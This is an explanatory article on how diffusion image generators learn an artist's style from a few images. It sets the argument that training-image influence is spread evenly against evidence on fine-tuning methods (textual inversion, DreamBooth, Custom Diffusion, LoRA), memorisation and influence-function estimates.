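# Imitating an artist's style from a few images, and how unevenly training examples influence a model

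## Background: image generators and the claim that influence is spread evenly

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2 brought these models to a wide public in 2022. Their developers trained them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web. Users can ask for almost any subject in almost any style, often including that of a named artist. If a model imitates an artist badly, a user can train it a little further on a few of that artist's works, sometimes only one, and it will then produce new pictures in a similar style.

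If a dozen pictures are enough for a convincing imitation, some pictures must matter a great deal. Yet with billions of training pictures, it seems that no single one can matter much. Much of the public and legal argument about image generators starts from the size of the training set, and often ends in the even-spread view, the strong claim that each training image contributes a tiny and roughly equal share to everything a model makes.

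### How a diffusion model is trained and how it generates

Most image generators of this period are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from pictures. One training step goes as follows. The training program takes a picture and its caption from the collection, picks a noise level at random, and mixes the picture with that much random static:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

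Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing but noise) as the level $t$ rises. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink the squared error:

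$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

The network trains on one picture after another. The training formula contains no term for storing pictures. The network can lower its error by learning patterns common to many images, such as how light falls on a face, but it can also do so by storing a picture that appears often enough in training.

A separate network called a text encoder turns the caption's words into lists of numbers (vectors). The first versions of Stable Diffusion use an existing encoder, already trained to match pictures with captions, and leave it unchanged. Inside the denoising network, each region of the picture draws on the word vectors most relevant to it, a mechanism called cross-attention. This helps the network guess what the noise hides, since a grey blur is more likely to be fur if the caption says "cat" than if it says "lighthouse". Training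 therefore links words to visual features, and it treats an artist's name like any other word. If the name often appears with pictures that look alike, users can later include it in a prompt to get that look.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, given the prompt, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, usually for a few dozen steps, until a picture remains. The prompt's pull can be turned up. Stable Diffusion's developers left out the caption in about a tenth of the later training, so the network can also denoise without text, and at each step the program can compare the two estimates and exaggerate the difference:

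$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big], \quad w>1$$

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which has about one forty-eighth as many numbers. Another network expands the result at the end. Some later generators use a different network design and predict a slightly different quantity, but they still train on captioned pictures with added noise.

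The large general training produces a base model, and fine-tuning trains that model further on a small, chosen set of examples. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) place both kinds of training in a chain of eight stages, from the making of the original works to the finished system, and note that different people may carry out different stages. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's drawings may have no connection to the company that trained it.

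Here, style means the features an artist's works share across subjects, such as line, colour, brushwork and composition. Content means what each work depicts. The content of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* (1967) is a swimming pool just after a dive. Its flat colour and hard edges belong to the style, and recur in other Hockney paintings of the time. Imitating a style is different from memorisation, which means reproducing a particular training image. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, which may raise copyright questions, but the picture is not memorised because no such picture existed before the model generated it.

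### The even-spread view and its arguments

The best-known argument that influence is spread evenly divides the model's size by the number of training images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties organisation, made it in a legal analysis of a class action that artists had brought over Stable Diffusion. The model takes up four gigabytes and the training collection holds more than five billion images, so the model contains less than one byte per image. A byte can distinguish 256 possibilities, while even the smallest image file takes up thousands of bytes.

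EFF concludes that the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images, contrary to what the artists' complaint suggested when it described training as compression. It also suggests that the copyrightable expression taken from each image "could be considered 'de minimis'", the legal term for an amount too small to infringe. EFF makes this point cautiously, as the last of three reasons for doubting that the model is itself an infringing derivative work, and it expressly sets aside whether the model stores a copy of any one image.

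The division gives a similarly small result with different inputs. LAION-5B, the public collection, lists 5.85 billion images, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) in the same lawsuit. The first Stable Diffusion models trained on the part with English captions, roughly two billion images, so a four-gigabyte model has about two bytes per image. File size probably overstates how much a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained language models on synthetic sequences and found that they could hold only 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight, although software commonly uses 32 bits for each. If image generators are similar, which that experiment did not test, a four-gigabyte model could store less than one bit for each image in the full LAION-5B. EFF's argument is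 sound as a statement about averages, and it probably overstates the space available per image.

EFF's second argument is about style. A model learns to imitate an artist from that artist's works and from other people's pictures with labels such as "in the style of" the artist, and EFF holds that much of the information comes from other people's pictures. The mechanism is plausible, given how captions work in training. EFF gives no measurement of how much these pictures contribute, and the amount presumably differs between a famous painter with thousands of imitators and an illustrator with none.

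The law firm Sterne Kessler says Stable Diffusion is designed so that no training image has "undue influence". Legal scholars who defend training argue that the link between works and outputs is weak, because the model abstracts features from many pictures, recombines them, and starts each new picture from random noise. On this account, a generated coffee cup draws on thousands of photographed cups, with little influence from any one of them. The scholars concede that if the training set had contained only one picture of a coffee cup, the model would in effect have stored that picture. The link is therefore weak only where the training set has many similar pictures, which it does not have for every subject.

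In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), the visual artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz compares training images to grains of sand. An artist who objects to each generated image, in this comparison, is like someone who accuses a stranger on a beach of building a sandcastle with their sand. Yavuz acknowledges that the comparison is flawed, because a prompt can make the system pick out particular training images.

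### Three claims that are easy to confuse

These arguments run together three claims:

- Averaged over the whole collection, the model stores very little information per image.
- Each image has very little effect on any given output.
- All images have about the same effect.

EFF's division supports the claim about average storage, but it does not show that effects are small or that they are equal.

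An average is compatible with almost any distribution. Suppose a model used one per cent of its four gigabytes to store a thousand of its training images. Each would get 40,000 bytes, enough for a small but recognisable picture, and the average over all five billion training images would still be 0.8 bytes.

Real models store some images far more fully than others. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, and found 109 near-copies. Sterne Kessler cites a success rate of 0.03%, which matches 109 out of 350,000 images. EFF cites odds below one in a million, which matches 109 out of 175 million generated pictures. Both use these figures to show that copying is rare, which is true, but a model that can reproduce about a hundred pictures almost whole, and hardly any of the others,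 stores its training images unevenly.

Duplication is not the only cause of memorization. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples (2026)* finds that diffusion models are more likely to memorize typical examples. Dataset properties mattered most in networks that were small relative to their data, which presumably include a generator with less than a byte per training image.

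A training image can have a large effect on a model even if the model stores little information from it. Suppose a model can already draw flat colour, hard outlines and swimming pools. Learning to associate that combination with one painter's name may take very little extra information, yet it changes what the model produces for every prompt containing that name. The images that supplied the association would then matter a good deal to those prompts and hardly at all to a request for a photograph of a bus. Because an image's effect depends on the output in question, a single figure per image cannot describe it.

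Even if every training image had only a tiny effect on an output, the effects could still be very unequal. One image might account for a millionth of the output and another for a ten-billionth, a share ten thousand times smaller. Small effects also add up. If shares summed, a hundred works by one artist at half a per cent each would make up half of the output. Artists who complain of imitation usually mean imitation of a body of work, so their complaint is not settled by showing that each picture's share is small.

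Hardly anyone says outright that all training images have equal influence. People imply it when they give a figure "per" image or compare the images to grains of sand. Some of the facts offered in support of this view count against it. If a picture in the style of Hokusai owes much to Hokusai's imitators, as EFF's second argument implies, then its main sources are Hokusai and those imitators, a very small fraction of the five billion images. Training was also uneven. After the first version of Stable Diffusion, the developers trained it further on images chosen for their looks, so some images were used more often than others to adjust the weights.

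One artist's share of a collection can also be legally irrelevant. In the artists' lawsuit, the plaintiffs expected Midjourney to argue that their works were a "very small fraction" of its data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California replied that this fraction does not matter under the fair-use factor the plaintiffs had cited.

### What "influence" means

Whether a training image "influenced" an output depends on how influence is tested. A generated picture can resemble a painting without having been influenced by it, though public arguments usually rely on resemblance as evidence. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) gives an example. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match in the training set, measured pixel by pixel, was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter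 Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed the influence of all of Jones's works and generated the picture again from the same starting noise, it was largely unchanged.

That test measures an example's influence by how much the output would change if the model had never trained on it. A model trained on collection $D$ produces the picture $y(D)$, and would have produced $y(D \setminus s)$ if it had trained without the item $s$, which may be one image or everything by one artist. The influence of $s$ is the distance between the two pictures, with the prompt and starting noise held fixed. Dai and Gifford use the largest such distance over all items to measure whether anything in the collection can be held responsible for the picture.

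When a collection is full of near-substitutes, removing any one item may have no noticeable effect on the model, even if all the items together have a very large influence. Zheng Dai accepts that this applies to art. In conversation with Yavuz, Dai says that a model could perhaps still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* with all of Hockney's work removed, because parodies and other echoes of the painting would remain, but that with every artwork taken out "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

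Recent support for the even-spread view has relied more on the effect of removing training examples than on the number of bytes per image. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which the two organisations submitted as outsiders to a copyright case, argues that the more data a model trains on, the less any individual example matters to a particular output. It cites *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of Dai and Gifford's work. The announcement is better evidence for this claim about small effects than the division by five billion, but the lawsuit concerns language models, and the announcement says it is an open question whether the result holds for them. The largest collection in the experiments had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion or more. Dai and Gifford also acknowledge that a model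 trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an output that depends on a single item.

Influence by addition is the change in a model when it trains on something new, however much it trained on before. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI (2024)* describes how Wang and colleagues used this in 2023 to test data attribution methods, which estimate the training examples that most influenced a given output. They fine-tuned a trained model on a new exemplar image and generated pictures from the result. Because they had added the exemplar themselves, they already knew one true source of those pictures.

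An image's measured influence can differ greatly depending on whether it is removed from a training set or added to one. Removing one drawing by a much-imitated artist from a collection of billions may have no detectable effect on the model, because similar pictures remain. But if a model is fine-tuned on that drawing alone, the drawing determines every change to the weights.

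## How a few images change a model

Adapting a model to an artist repeats the training step described above, but with pictures from the exemplar set, the few images to which the user wants to adapt the model. The program also usually adjusts far fewer numbers. The best-known methods date from 2021 and 2022 and differ mainly in whether the program may change a single word vector, a small part of the denoising network, or the whole network.

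### Learning a new word

Textual inversion leaves the denoising network and the text encoder's existing weights unchanged. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) presented the method as a way to prompt for something that a user has pictures of but cannot describe. The text encoder first looks up each word of the caption in a table that holds one vector per word or part of a word. Textual inversion adds one entry for an invented word, written $S_*$, and training adjusts only that entry.

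The user supplies three to five images. For a style, the program pairs them with captions such as "A painting in the style of $S_*$". It gives the new word the vector of some ordinary word that roughly fits, and then searches for the vector with the lowest error:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2$$

Here $c(v)$ is the encoded caption with the vector $v$ in the new word's place, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise levels and random noise. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but training changes only $v$ and keeps the network's weights $\theta$ fixed. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics processors. The user can then put the new word into any prompt, such as "a lighthouse in the style of $S_*$".

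Gal and colleagues tried textual inversion on the work of two illustrators, QinniArt and David Revoy, and show new subjects in a recognisably similar style. For most of the pictures in the paper, they generated 16 candidates and chose the best by hand, so the examples show what the method can do more than what it usually does. Their measurements cover many kinds of concept, mostly objects. Measured with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the generated pictures were about as similar to the exemplars as the exemplars were to one another. Gal and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because CLIP is more sensitive to what a picture shows than to exact shapes, which textual inversion tends to miss. They say that capturing the essence of a concept is often enough for artistic uses.

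The method can also overfit, which means fitting the few images so closely that the result is useless for anything else. The farther the learned vector is from those of real words, the more detail it captures from the example images, but the less closely the generated pictures follow the rest of the prompt. Users can adjust this balance by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the vector during training.

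Subject matter also leaks into the learned style, because nothing in the loss separates the two. If all five exemplars are harbour scenes, a vector that produces boats lowers the error just as one that produces the right brushwork does, so $S_*$ may come to represent both. Including "in the style of" in the caption helps only as far as the model already associates that phrase with style. Gal and colleagues tried giving each image an extra word to absorb its peculiarities, leaving the shared features to $S_*$. This could not remove a subject that all the exemplars share, and neither it nor their other elaborations improved on using a single word.

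Textual inversion cannot damage the model's general ability, because it does not change the model's weights. A user who leaves the new word out of the prompt gets exactly what the base model would have produced.

### Training the whole network

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead adjusts every layer of the denoising network, using three to five images of one subject, such as somebody's dog. Each image gets the caption "a V dog", where V stands for a rare string of characters that has few associations in the model. Training changes the weights until they link the string to this particular dog. About 1,000 steps are enough, which took five minutes with Stable Diffusion on one graphics processor.

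Adjusting so many weights using so few pictures causes two problems. The model starts to repeat the poses and backgrounds in those pictures. It also loses the ability to generate other dogs, a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Every caption contains the word "dog" and every picture shows the same animal, so training can lower the error by making "dog" mean that animal.

Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. Before training starts, the base model generates about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog". Training then uses these pictures alongside the exemplars, and the loss has a term for each. For a network that estimates noise, it is

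$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c')\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $x_t$ is a noisy exemplar and $c$ is its caption, "a V dog". In the second, $x'_{t'}$ is a noisy version of a picture the model generated earlier, and $c'$ is the plain caption "a dog". The second term grows if the model gets worse at denoising these earlier pictures. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and Ruiz and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, which weights both terms equally. To minimize the total error, the model must treat the two captions differently, so it associates the new dog with V and still associates the earlier dogs with "dog".

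Ruiz and colleagues tested the remedy by fine-tuning Imagen, a Google image generator, on 15 subjects with and without the second term. They then asked for random members of the subject's class and measured how closely these resembled the subject, using DINO, a network that compares the visual details of pictures. The similarity fell from 0.664 without the term to 0.493 with it, so the model kept more of its ability to depict other members of the class. Pictures of the subject itself became slightly less faithful, with their score falling from 0.712 to 0.684.

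Ruiz and colleagues then compared DreamBooth with textual inversion, both on Stable Diffusion. DreamBooth scored 0.668 for fidelity to the subject and textual inversion scored 0.569, while real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 when compared with one another. Human judges preferred DreamBooth's likeness in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%. For fidelity to the prompt, they preferred DreamBooth in 81% and textual inversion in 12%.

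These tests used animals and objects. For a style, a user would replace "dog" with something like "painting" and have the base model generate a set of ordinary paintings to preserve. The failures that Ruiz and colleagues report could easily happen with a style too. In one, a backpack changed colour to suit the scene in the prompt because the model had not separated the object from its surroundings. In another, a prompt close to the setting of the original photographs produced near-copies of them. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a harbour painter's work and then asks for a harbour likewise risks getting near-copies of the original paintings.

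### Training a small part of the network

In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated which weights needed to change. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's entire denoising network on new concepts and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size. The cross-attention layers, through which the caption influences the image, changed much more than the rest, although they hold only 5% of the weights.

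Their method, Custom Diffusion, therefore trains only the parts of cross-attention that receive text. Each such layer multiplies the picture's features $f$ and the caption's word vectors $c$ by three matrices:

$$Q = W^q f,\quad K = W^k c,\quad V = W^v c,\qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ measures how relevant each word is to each region of the picture, $d$ is a scaling constant, and the softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The matrix $W^k$ affects where in the picture a word acts, and $W^v$ affects what the word contributes there. Custom Diffusion adjusts only $W^k$, $W^v$ and the vector of a new word. It minimises the usual squared error in the noise estimate. A run has 250 steps of eight pictures each and takes about six minutes on two graphics processors.

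In the main tests, nine of the ten concepts had between four and twelve images, seven on average. The tenth, "moongate" (a circular garden gate), had 135. Kumari and colleagues also adapted the model to the styles of two artists, Mia Tang and Aaron Hertzmann, using 13 and 15 images respectively. They show example pictures for these but give no scores.

For objects, pets and scenes, training this small part worked about as well as training everything. Kumari and colleagues compared Custom Diffusion with a version that adjusted the whole denoising network. Both scored 0.795 on fidelity to the prompt, and Custom Diffusion scored slightly higher on likeness to the exemplars, 0.775 against 0.748. Textual inversion had the highest likeness, 0.827, but the lowest fidelity to the prompt, 0.670. Kumari and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model can score well on likeness by redrawing the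 exemplars whatever the prompt says. Ruiz and colleagues had found textual inversion worse on both measures, so its likeness score depends a good deal on the set-up.

Custom Diffusion can still harm the model. After training only on pictures of moongates, the model responded to the prompt "a moon" with something like a moongate. To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues added 200 real pictures whose captions resembled the one used in training. They measured forgetting as the statistical distance between generated pictures and real ones with similar captions, so lower scores are better. The untouched model scored 22.3, and Custom Diffusion scored 21.0 with the real pictures and 32.6 without them. Using pictures generated by the base model instead, as DreamBooth does, gave a score of 34.7, no better than using no extra pictures. This seems to conflict with the benefit Ruiz and colleagues found.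 Custom Diffusion's higher learning rate may explain the difference, and the comparison with real photographs also penalises flaws in the generated pictures that Ruiz and colleagues' measure would miss.

Kumari and colleagues also noticed that most of the change in the matrices lay along a few directions, so a much simpler matrix could approximate it. Storing only this simpler matrix made the file five times smaller with little effect on the results.

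Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds this simplicity in from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank, $r$, is the number of independent directions along which the add-on can act. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so $BA$ is also zero and training begins from the unaltered base model. In an image generator, the loss is again the squared error in the noise estimate, with an optional prior-preservation term.

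A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 weights. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ have 768 × 4 = 3,072 numbers each, or 6,144 together, about 1% as many as the matrix. The saving shrinks as the rank rises. At rank 384 the add-on has as many numbers as the matrix, and at rank 512 it has a third more.

Very low ranks are often enough. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in each layer of the language model GPT-3 so that it would turn questions into database queries. It scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, compared with 73.8% when they adjusted all 175 billion weights.

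*Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the use of LoRA for image generators as recent. By 2026 it was the standard choice, according to *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (Shenaj, Errica and Carta, 2026). The paper notes that the platforms Civitai and Hugging Face host thousands of models adapted to particular subjects or styles, most of them made with LoRA. LoRA add-ons are popular partly because people can share them separately from the base model. A user can download one for a given style and later swap it for another.

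LoRA still has the usual failures, and the choice of rank determines which one dominates. Shenaj and colleagues trained add-ons for 29 subjects at ranks from 8 to 512, using 1,000 steps with one picture per step. At low ranks the model often got a subject's colours wrong, and at rank 512 it often ignored the background the prompt asked for. They also cite earlier work on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023, which found that some blocks of the network matter more for content and others for style. Training only the style blocks is one way to reduce the leaking of subject matter. Shenaj and colleagues tested SDXL and KOALA-700m, a smaller model also from 2023. The other image experiments described so far used models from 2022 or earlier, so none of them covers the newest generators.

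### How often a model sees each image

Published training settings can be used to compare how often a picture is used in pretraining and in fine-tuning. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives the settings up to version 1.4. Each step used 2,048 pictures, and the four stages took 237,000, 194,000, 515,000 and 225,000 steps, or 1,171,000 in total. Training therefore used about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats. Spread over roughly two billion captioned images, that is little more than one use per image.

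The showings were spread very unevenly across the images. Only the first stage used the whole English-language collection, and its 485 million showings could have reached at most about a quarter of the images. The second stage used 170 million high-resolution pictures, showing each one 2.3 times on average. The last two stages used pictures that had passed a filter for estimated attractiveness. If the first stage drew its images at random, a small or plain picture had about a three-in-four chance of never being used. The developers also did not remove duplicates, so a picture with a hundred copies in the collection had a hundred chances to be shown.

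A typical LoRA fine-tuning run trains on one image per step for 1,000 steps. With five images, the model trains on each one 200 times, roughly 170 times as often as on the average pretraining image.

This understates the difference, because each pretraining step adjusts the weights using 2,048 images, while each fine-tuning step uses a single exemplar. By this count, the average pretraining image accounts for about 0.0006 of one step and each exemplar for 200 steps, over 300,000 times as much. Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps. DreamBooth's learning rate for Stable Diffusion was a twentieth of the highest rate in pretraining, which would bring the ratio down to about 17,000. The figure is crude, since the training software also rescales each step according to earlier ones, and DreamBooth's extra pictures contribute to each step. Even so, an exemplar clearly affects the final weights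 far more than its share of all the training pictures would suggest.

The number of times a method trains on an image is a poor measure of that image's influence when the methods differ. Custom Diffusion trains on each example image about 140 times, if there are seven of them and other pictures make up half of every batch. Textual inversion trains on each of five example images at least 4,000 times but changes only one vector.

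### How many bytes each image gets

The base model's size divided by its number of training images is a byte or two per image, but the ratio is very different for adapted models. A Custom Diffusion file is 75 megabytes (MB). If it was trained on seven images, that is nearly 11 MB per image, more than many photographs take up. The vector that textual inversion learns for Stable Diffusion has 768 four-byte numbers, or about 3 kilobytes (KB) for all the example images together.

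| What the file holds | Size | Images | Size per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, the base model | 4 GB | about 2 billion | 2 bytes |
| One textual-inversion vector | 3 KB | 5 | 600 bytes |
| Custom Diffusion, compressed | 15 MB | 7 | 2 MB |
| Custom Diffusion | 75 MB | 7 | 11 MB |
| LoRA for SDXL, rank chosen layer by layer | 400 MB | 5 | 80 MB |
| LoRA for SDXL, rank 512 | 2.8 GB | 5 | 560 MB |
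| DreamBooth, the whole adapted model | 3 GB | 5 | 600 MB |

Bytes per image is a poor measure of how much an image influences a model. Each way of adapting a model gives an image more bytes than pretraining does on average, as one would expect if exemplars matter more. But the figure varies by a factor of a million among the adapted models, and it is implausible that an image matters a million times more in DreamBooth than in textual inversion. The two LoRA files are more direct evidence. Shenaj and colleagues let the rank vary from layer to layer during training and got a 0.4 GB file that did about as well as the 2.8 GB file at rank 512.

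The size of such a file usually depends on a setting that the user chose before training. A LoRA add-on of a given rank takes up the same space whether it is trained on five images or five hundred, and even if training fails. Still, the bytes-per-image argument is right that file size limits how much a file can store. A three-kilobyte textual-inversion vector cannot hold five detailed paintings, so if it reproduced one of its training images almost exactly, most of the picture would have to come from the frozen model.

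A small amount of information can have a large influence on what a model draws. Suppose a model can already draw in a million distinct styles. Picking one of them takes twenty bits, because twenty yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities. Those twenty bits, which fit in less than three bytes, would set the look of every picture the user went on to make.

### Selecting and teaching

The example of the million styles describes one extreme of what fine-tuning can do. Training on the exemplars may select an ability the model already has and tie it to a word. It may also teach the model a new ability by changing the weights so that it can make pictures it could not make before.

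Textual inversion uses the few images to find a vector for a new word. It never changes the model's weights, so the base model could already have made every picture the new word produces, given the same vector and starting noise. If those pictures come close to an artist's style, the base model could already produce something close to that style.

Even so, users could not necessarily have found the style by typing a prompt. The learned vector usually lies between or beyond the vectors of real words. To test how well ordinary language could replace it, Gal and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe each concept well enough for an artist to recreate it, in up to 12 words or in up to 30. Pictures generated from the descriptions resembled the originals less than pictures generated from the learned word, and longer descriptions also made it harder to place the concept in a new scene. When an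 artist's name has no effect in a prompt, a few images can thus let users call up at will a style that the model could already produce but that they could not reach with words.

Methods that change a model's weights can also teach it new things, but they still rely heavily on its existing knowledge. Ruiz and colleagues trained a model on four photographs of a cat, all taken from the front, and it generated images of the cat from behind. The general shape of a cat's back must have come from pretraining. They also trained models with the wrong noun in the caption. When they called a backpack a "can", the model sometimes generated cylindrical backpacks. Similarity to the subject averaged 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. The photographs were the same each time, so the difference came from how well the caption connected them to what the model had already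 learned.

In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues took the directions along which a rank-4 LoRA update acted and measured how strongly the original weight matrix already acted along them. Its strength was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own strongest directions. The update had a strength of 6.91, more than twenty times the original matrix's strength along the same directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but hardly used. This evidence comes from a single layer of a language model. Kumari and colleagues found that the changes in Stable Diffusion also lie along a few directions, which fits this account, but they did not check whether the original weights already acted along those directions.

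Selection has limits, as the gap between textual inversion and DreamBooth suggests. DreamBooth produces a better likeness, which Ruiz and colleagues attribute to textual inversion being limited to what the frozen model can express. *Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026) also says that methods that fine-tune the network achieve better fidelity, and that text vectors are weak at expressing spatial structure. This may matter little for an artist known for colour and brushwork, but it could matter more for one whose style depends on composition. Similarly, Hu and colleagues would not expect a small rank to be enough to adapt a language model to a task in a language it had never learned. An image generator that had seen only photographs might have similar difficulty imitating woodcuts.

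If fine-tuning mostly selects, it is hard to divide the credit for a picture between the exemplars and the pretraining images. Without the five exemplars, the user would get a picture in some other style, and without the billions of pretraining images, there would be no usable picture at all. Each set therefore has a very large influence when measured by removal, but the two influences are not shares of a single total. It can be true both that most of the skill came from pretraining and that five images determined the style. Wang and colleagues' test in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) was possible because the exemplars determine the style.

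Textual inversion does not show where the ability it selects came from. The base model in Gal and colleagues' experiments had trained on 400 million pictures from the web. Those may have included works by QinniArt and David Revoy, who both published widely online, or by people who drew like them. If so, the new word would partly have recovered what the model had learned from those works. Or the model may have pieced the styles together from thousands of unrelated pictures, as the even-spread view would suggest. The generated pictures look the same either way, so researchers need to know what the base model trained on to tell which happened, as they do for the model trained without paintings, described in a later section.

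## What theory says about how influence is distributed

The most direct way to measure an image's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of two billion images would take too much computation. Researchers instead estimate an example's effect from a single trained model, or study simplified models of learning that they can solve exactly.

### Estimating the effect of one example

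Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from classical statistics to modern machine learning. Suppose a training example $z$ counted for slightly more in training than it did. The influence function gives the rate at which the model's loss on some test example would then change:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

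Here $L$ is the loss and $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights. The gradient on the right shows the direction and strength with which the example $z$ pushes the weights. The gradient on the left shows which changes to the weights would affect the test example. The inverse of the Hessian $H$ sits between them, where $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. $H^{-1}$ shrinks a push in directions where many other examples hold the weights in place and enlarges it where few do. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples lowers its weight in the average training loss by $1/n$, so the estimated change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

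The effect of one example depends on how many examples constrain the weights in the same direction, not on the size of the whole collection. $H$ is an average over all $n$ examples, so if only $k$ of them constrain the weights in some direction, the curvature there is proportional to $k/n$ and its inverse to $n/k$. Multiplying that inverse by the factor $1/n$ makes the effect of one of these examples proportional to $1/k$. The factor $1/n$ therefore does not by itself support the even-spread view.

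One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how much training examples can differ in influence. They removed most of the young children from a set of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a simple model on the remaining patients, about 20,000 in all, to predict who would return. When the model misjudged a child in the test set, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the error as the next most influential patient.

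The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the change in weighting is small. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between the estimates and those results was still 0.86. Large networks are harder because many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well and developers stop training early. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that the estimates match retraining poorly under these conditions. The estimates instead approximate a smaller change, in which the example shifts the model while a penalty keeps it close to its present weights and outputs. They would probably miss an example's role in a larger reorganisation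 of the network.

Another problem is that the formula estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' effects, but real effects do not simply add. Koh and Liang left the effect of a whole subpopulation as an open question, and an artist's body of work is one such subpopulation.

### A toy model of one artist's share

A toy model illustrates why effects do not add, and when influence spreads or concentrates, though it does not describe any real generator. In this model, the look a generator produces for an artist's name is a weighted average of the relevant training images.

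The collection holds 2 billion images, of which 200 are by one artist. Each of those works counts for one two-billionth of the average of the whole collection, but for 1/200 of the average for the artist's name, which is ten million times as much. If the model also draws on similar artists, whose pictures have a combined weight of 800, the artist's own works supply 200 of 1,000 parts, or 20%.

In another example, the artist's work is missing from the collection, so at first the model can only borrow, again with a weight of 800. A user then fine-tunes the model on 20 of this artist's works, showing it each one 100 times. If each showing counts as one part, the 20 works supply 2,000 of the 2,800 parts, or 71%.

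| Case | Weight of own works | Borrowed weight | Share of all own works | Share of one work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 works, no similar artists | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 200 works, some similar artists | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 200 works, a much-imitated artist | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 20 works, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 800 | 71% | 3.6% |

The two billion images do not affect these shares. Adding another billion photographs of buses would leave them all unchanged, while adding a few thousand close imitations would lower them. EFF and Chamber of Progress argued in their 2026 brief that each example matters less as the collection grows. That holds here only if the new data include substitutes for the old.

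The toy model also shows why removing works one at a time understates their combined influence. Removing one of the 20 exemplars lowers the artist's share only from 71.4% to 70.4%, because the other 19 make up for most of the loss. The 20 individual losses add up to about 21 percentage points, but removing all 20 works together lowers the share by 71. The difference is smaller for the 200 works in the base model, where the individual losses add up to 16 points and removing all the works lowers the share by 20.

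Real networks violate the toy model's assumptions in several ways. They do not average pictures, which would turn 200 paintings into a blur. A work's influence also depends on the rest of the prompt, so a painter's harbour scenes matter more in a request for a harbour. Different showings of an image do not count equally either. A fine-tuning step on one image probably changes the network's weights more than that image's part in a pretraining step does, which would make the 71% figure too low. The hundredth showing presumably changes them less than the first, which would make the figure too high.

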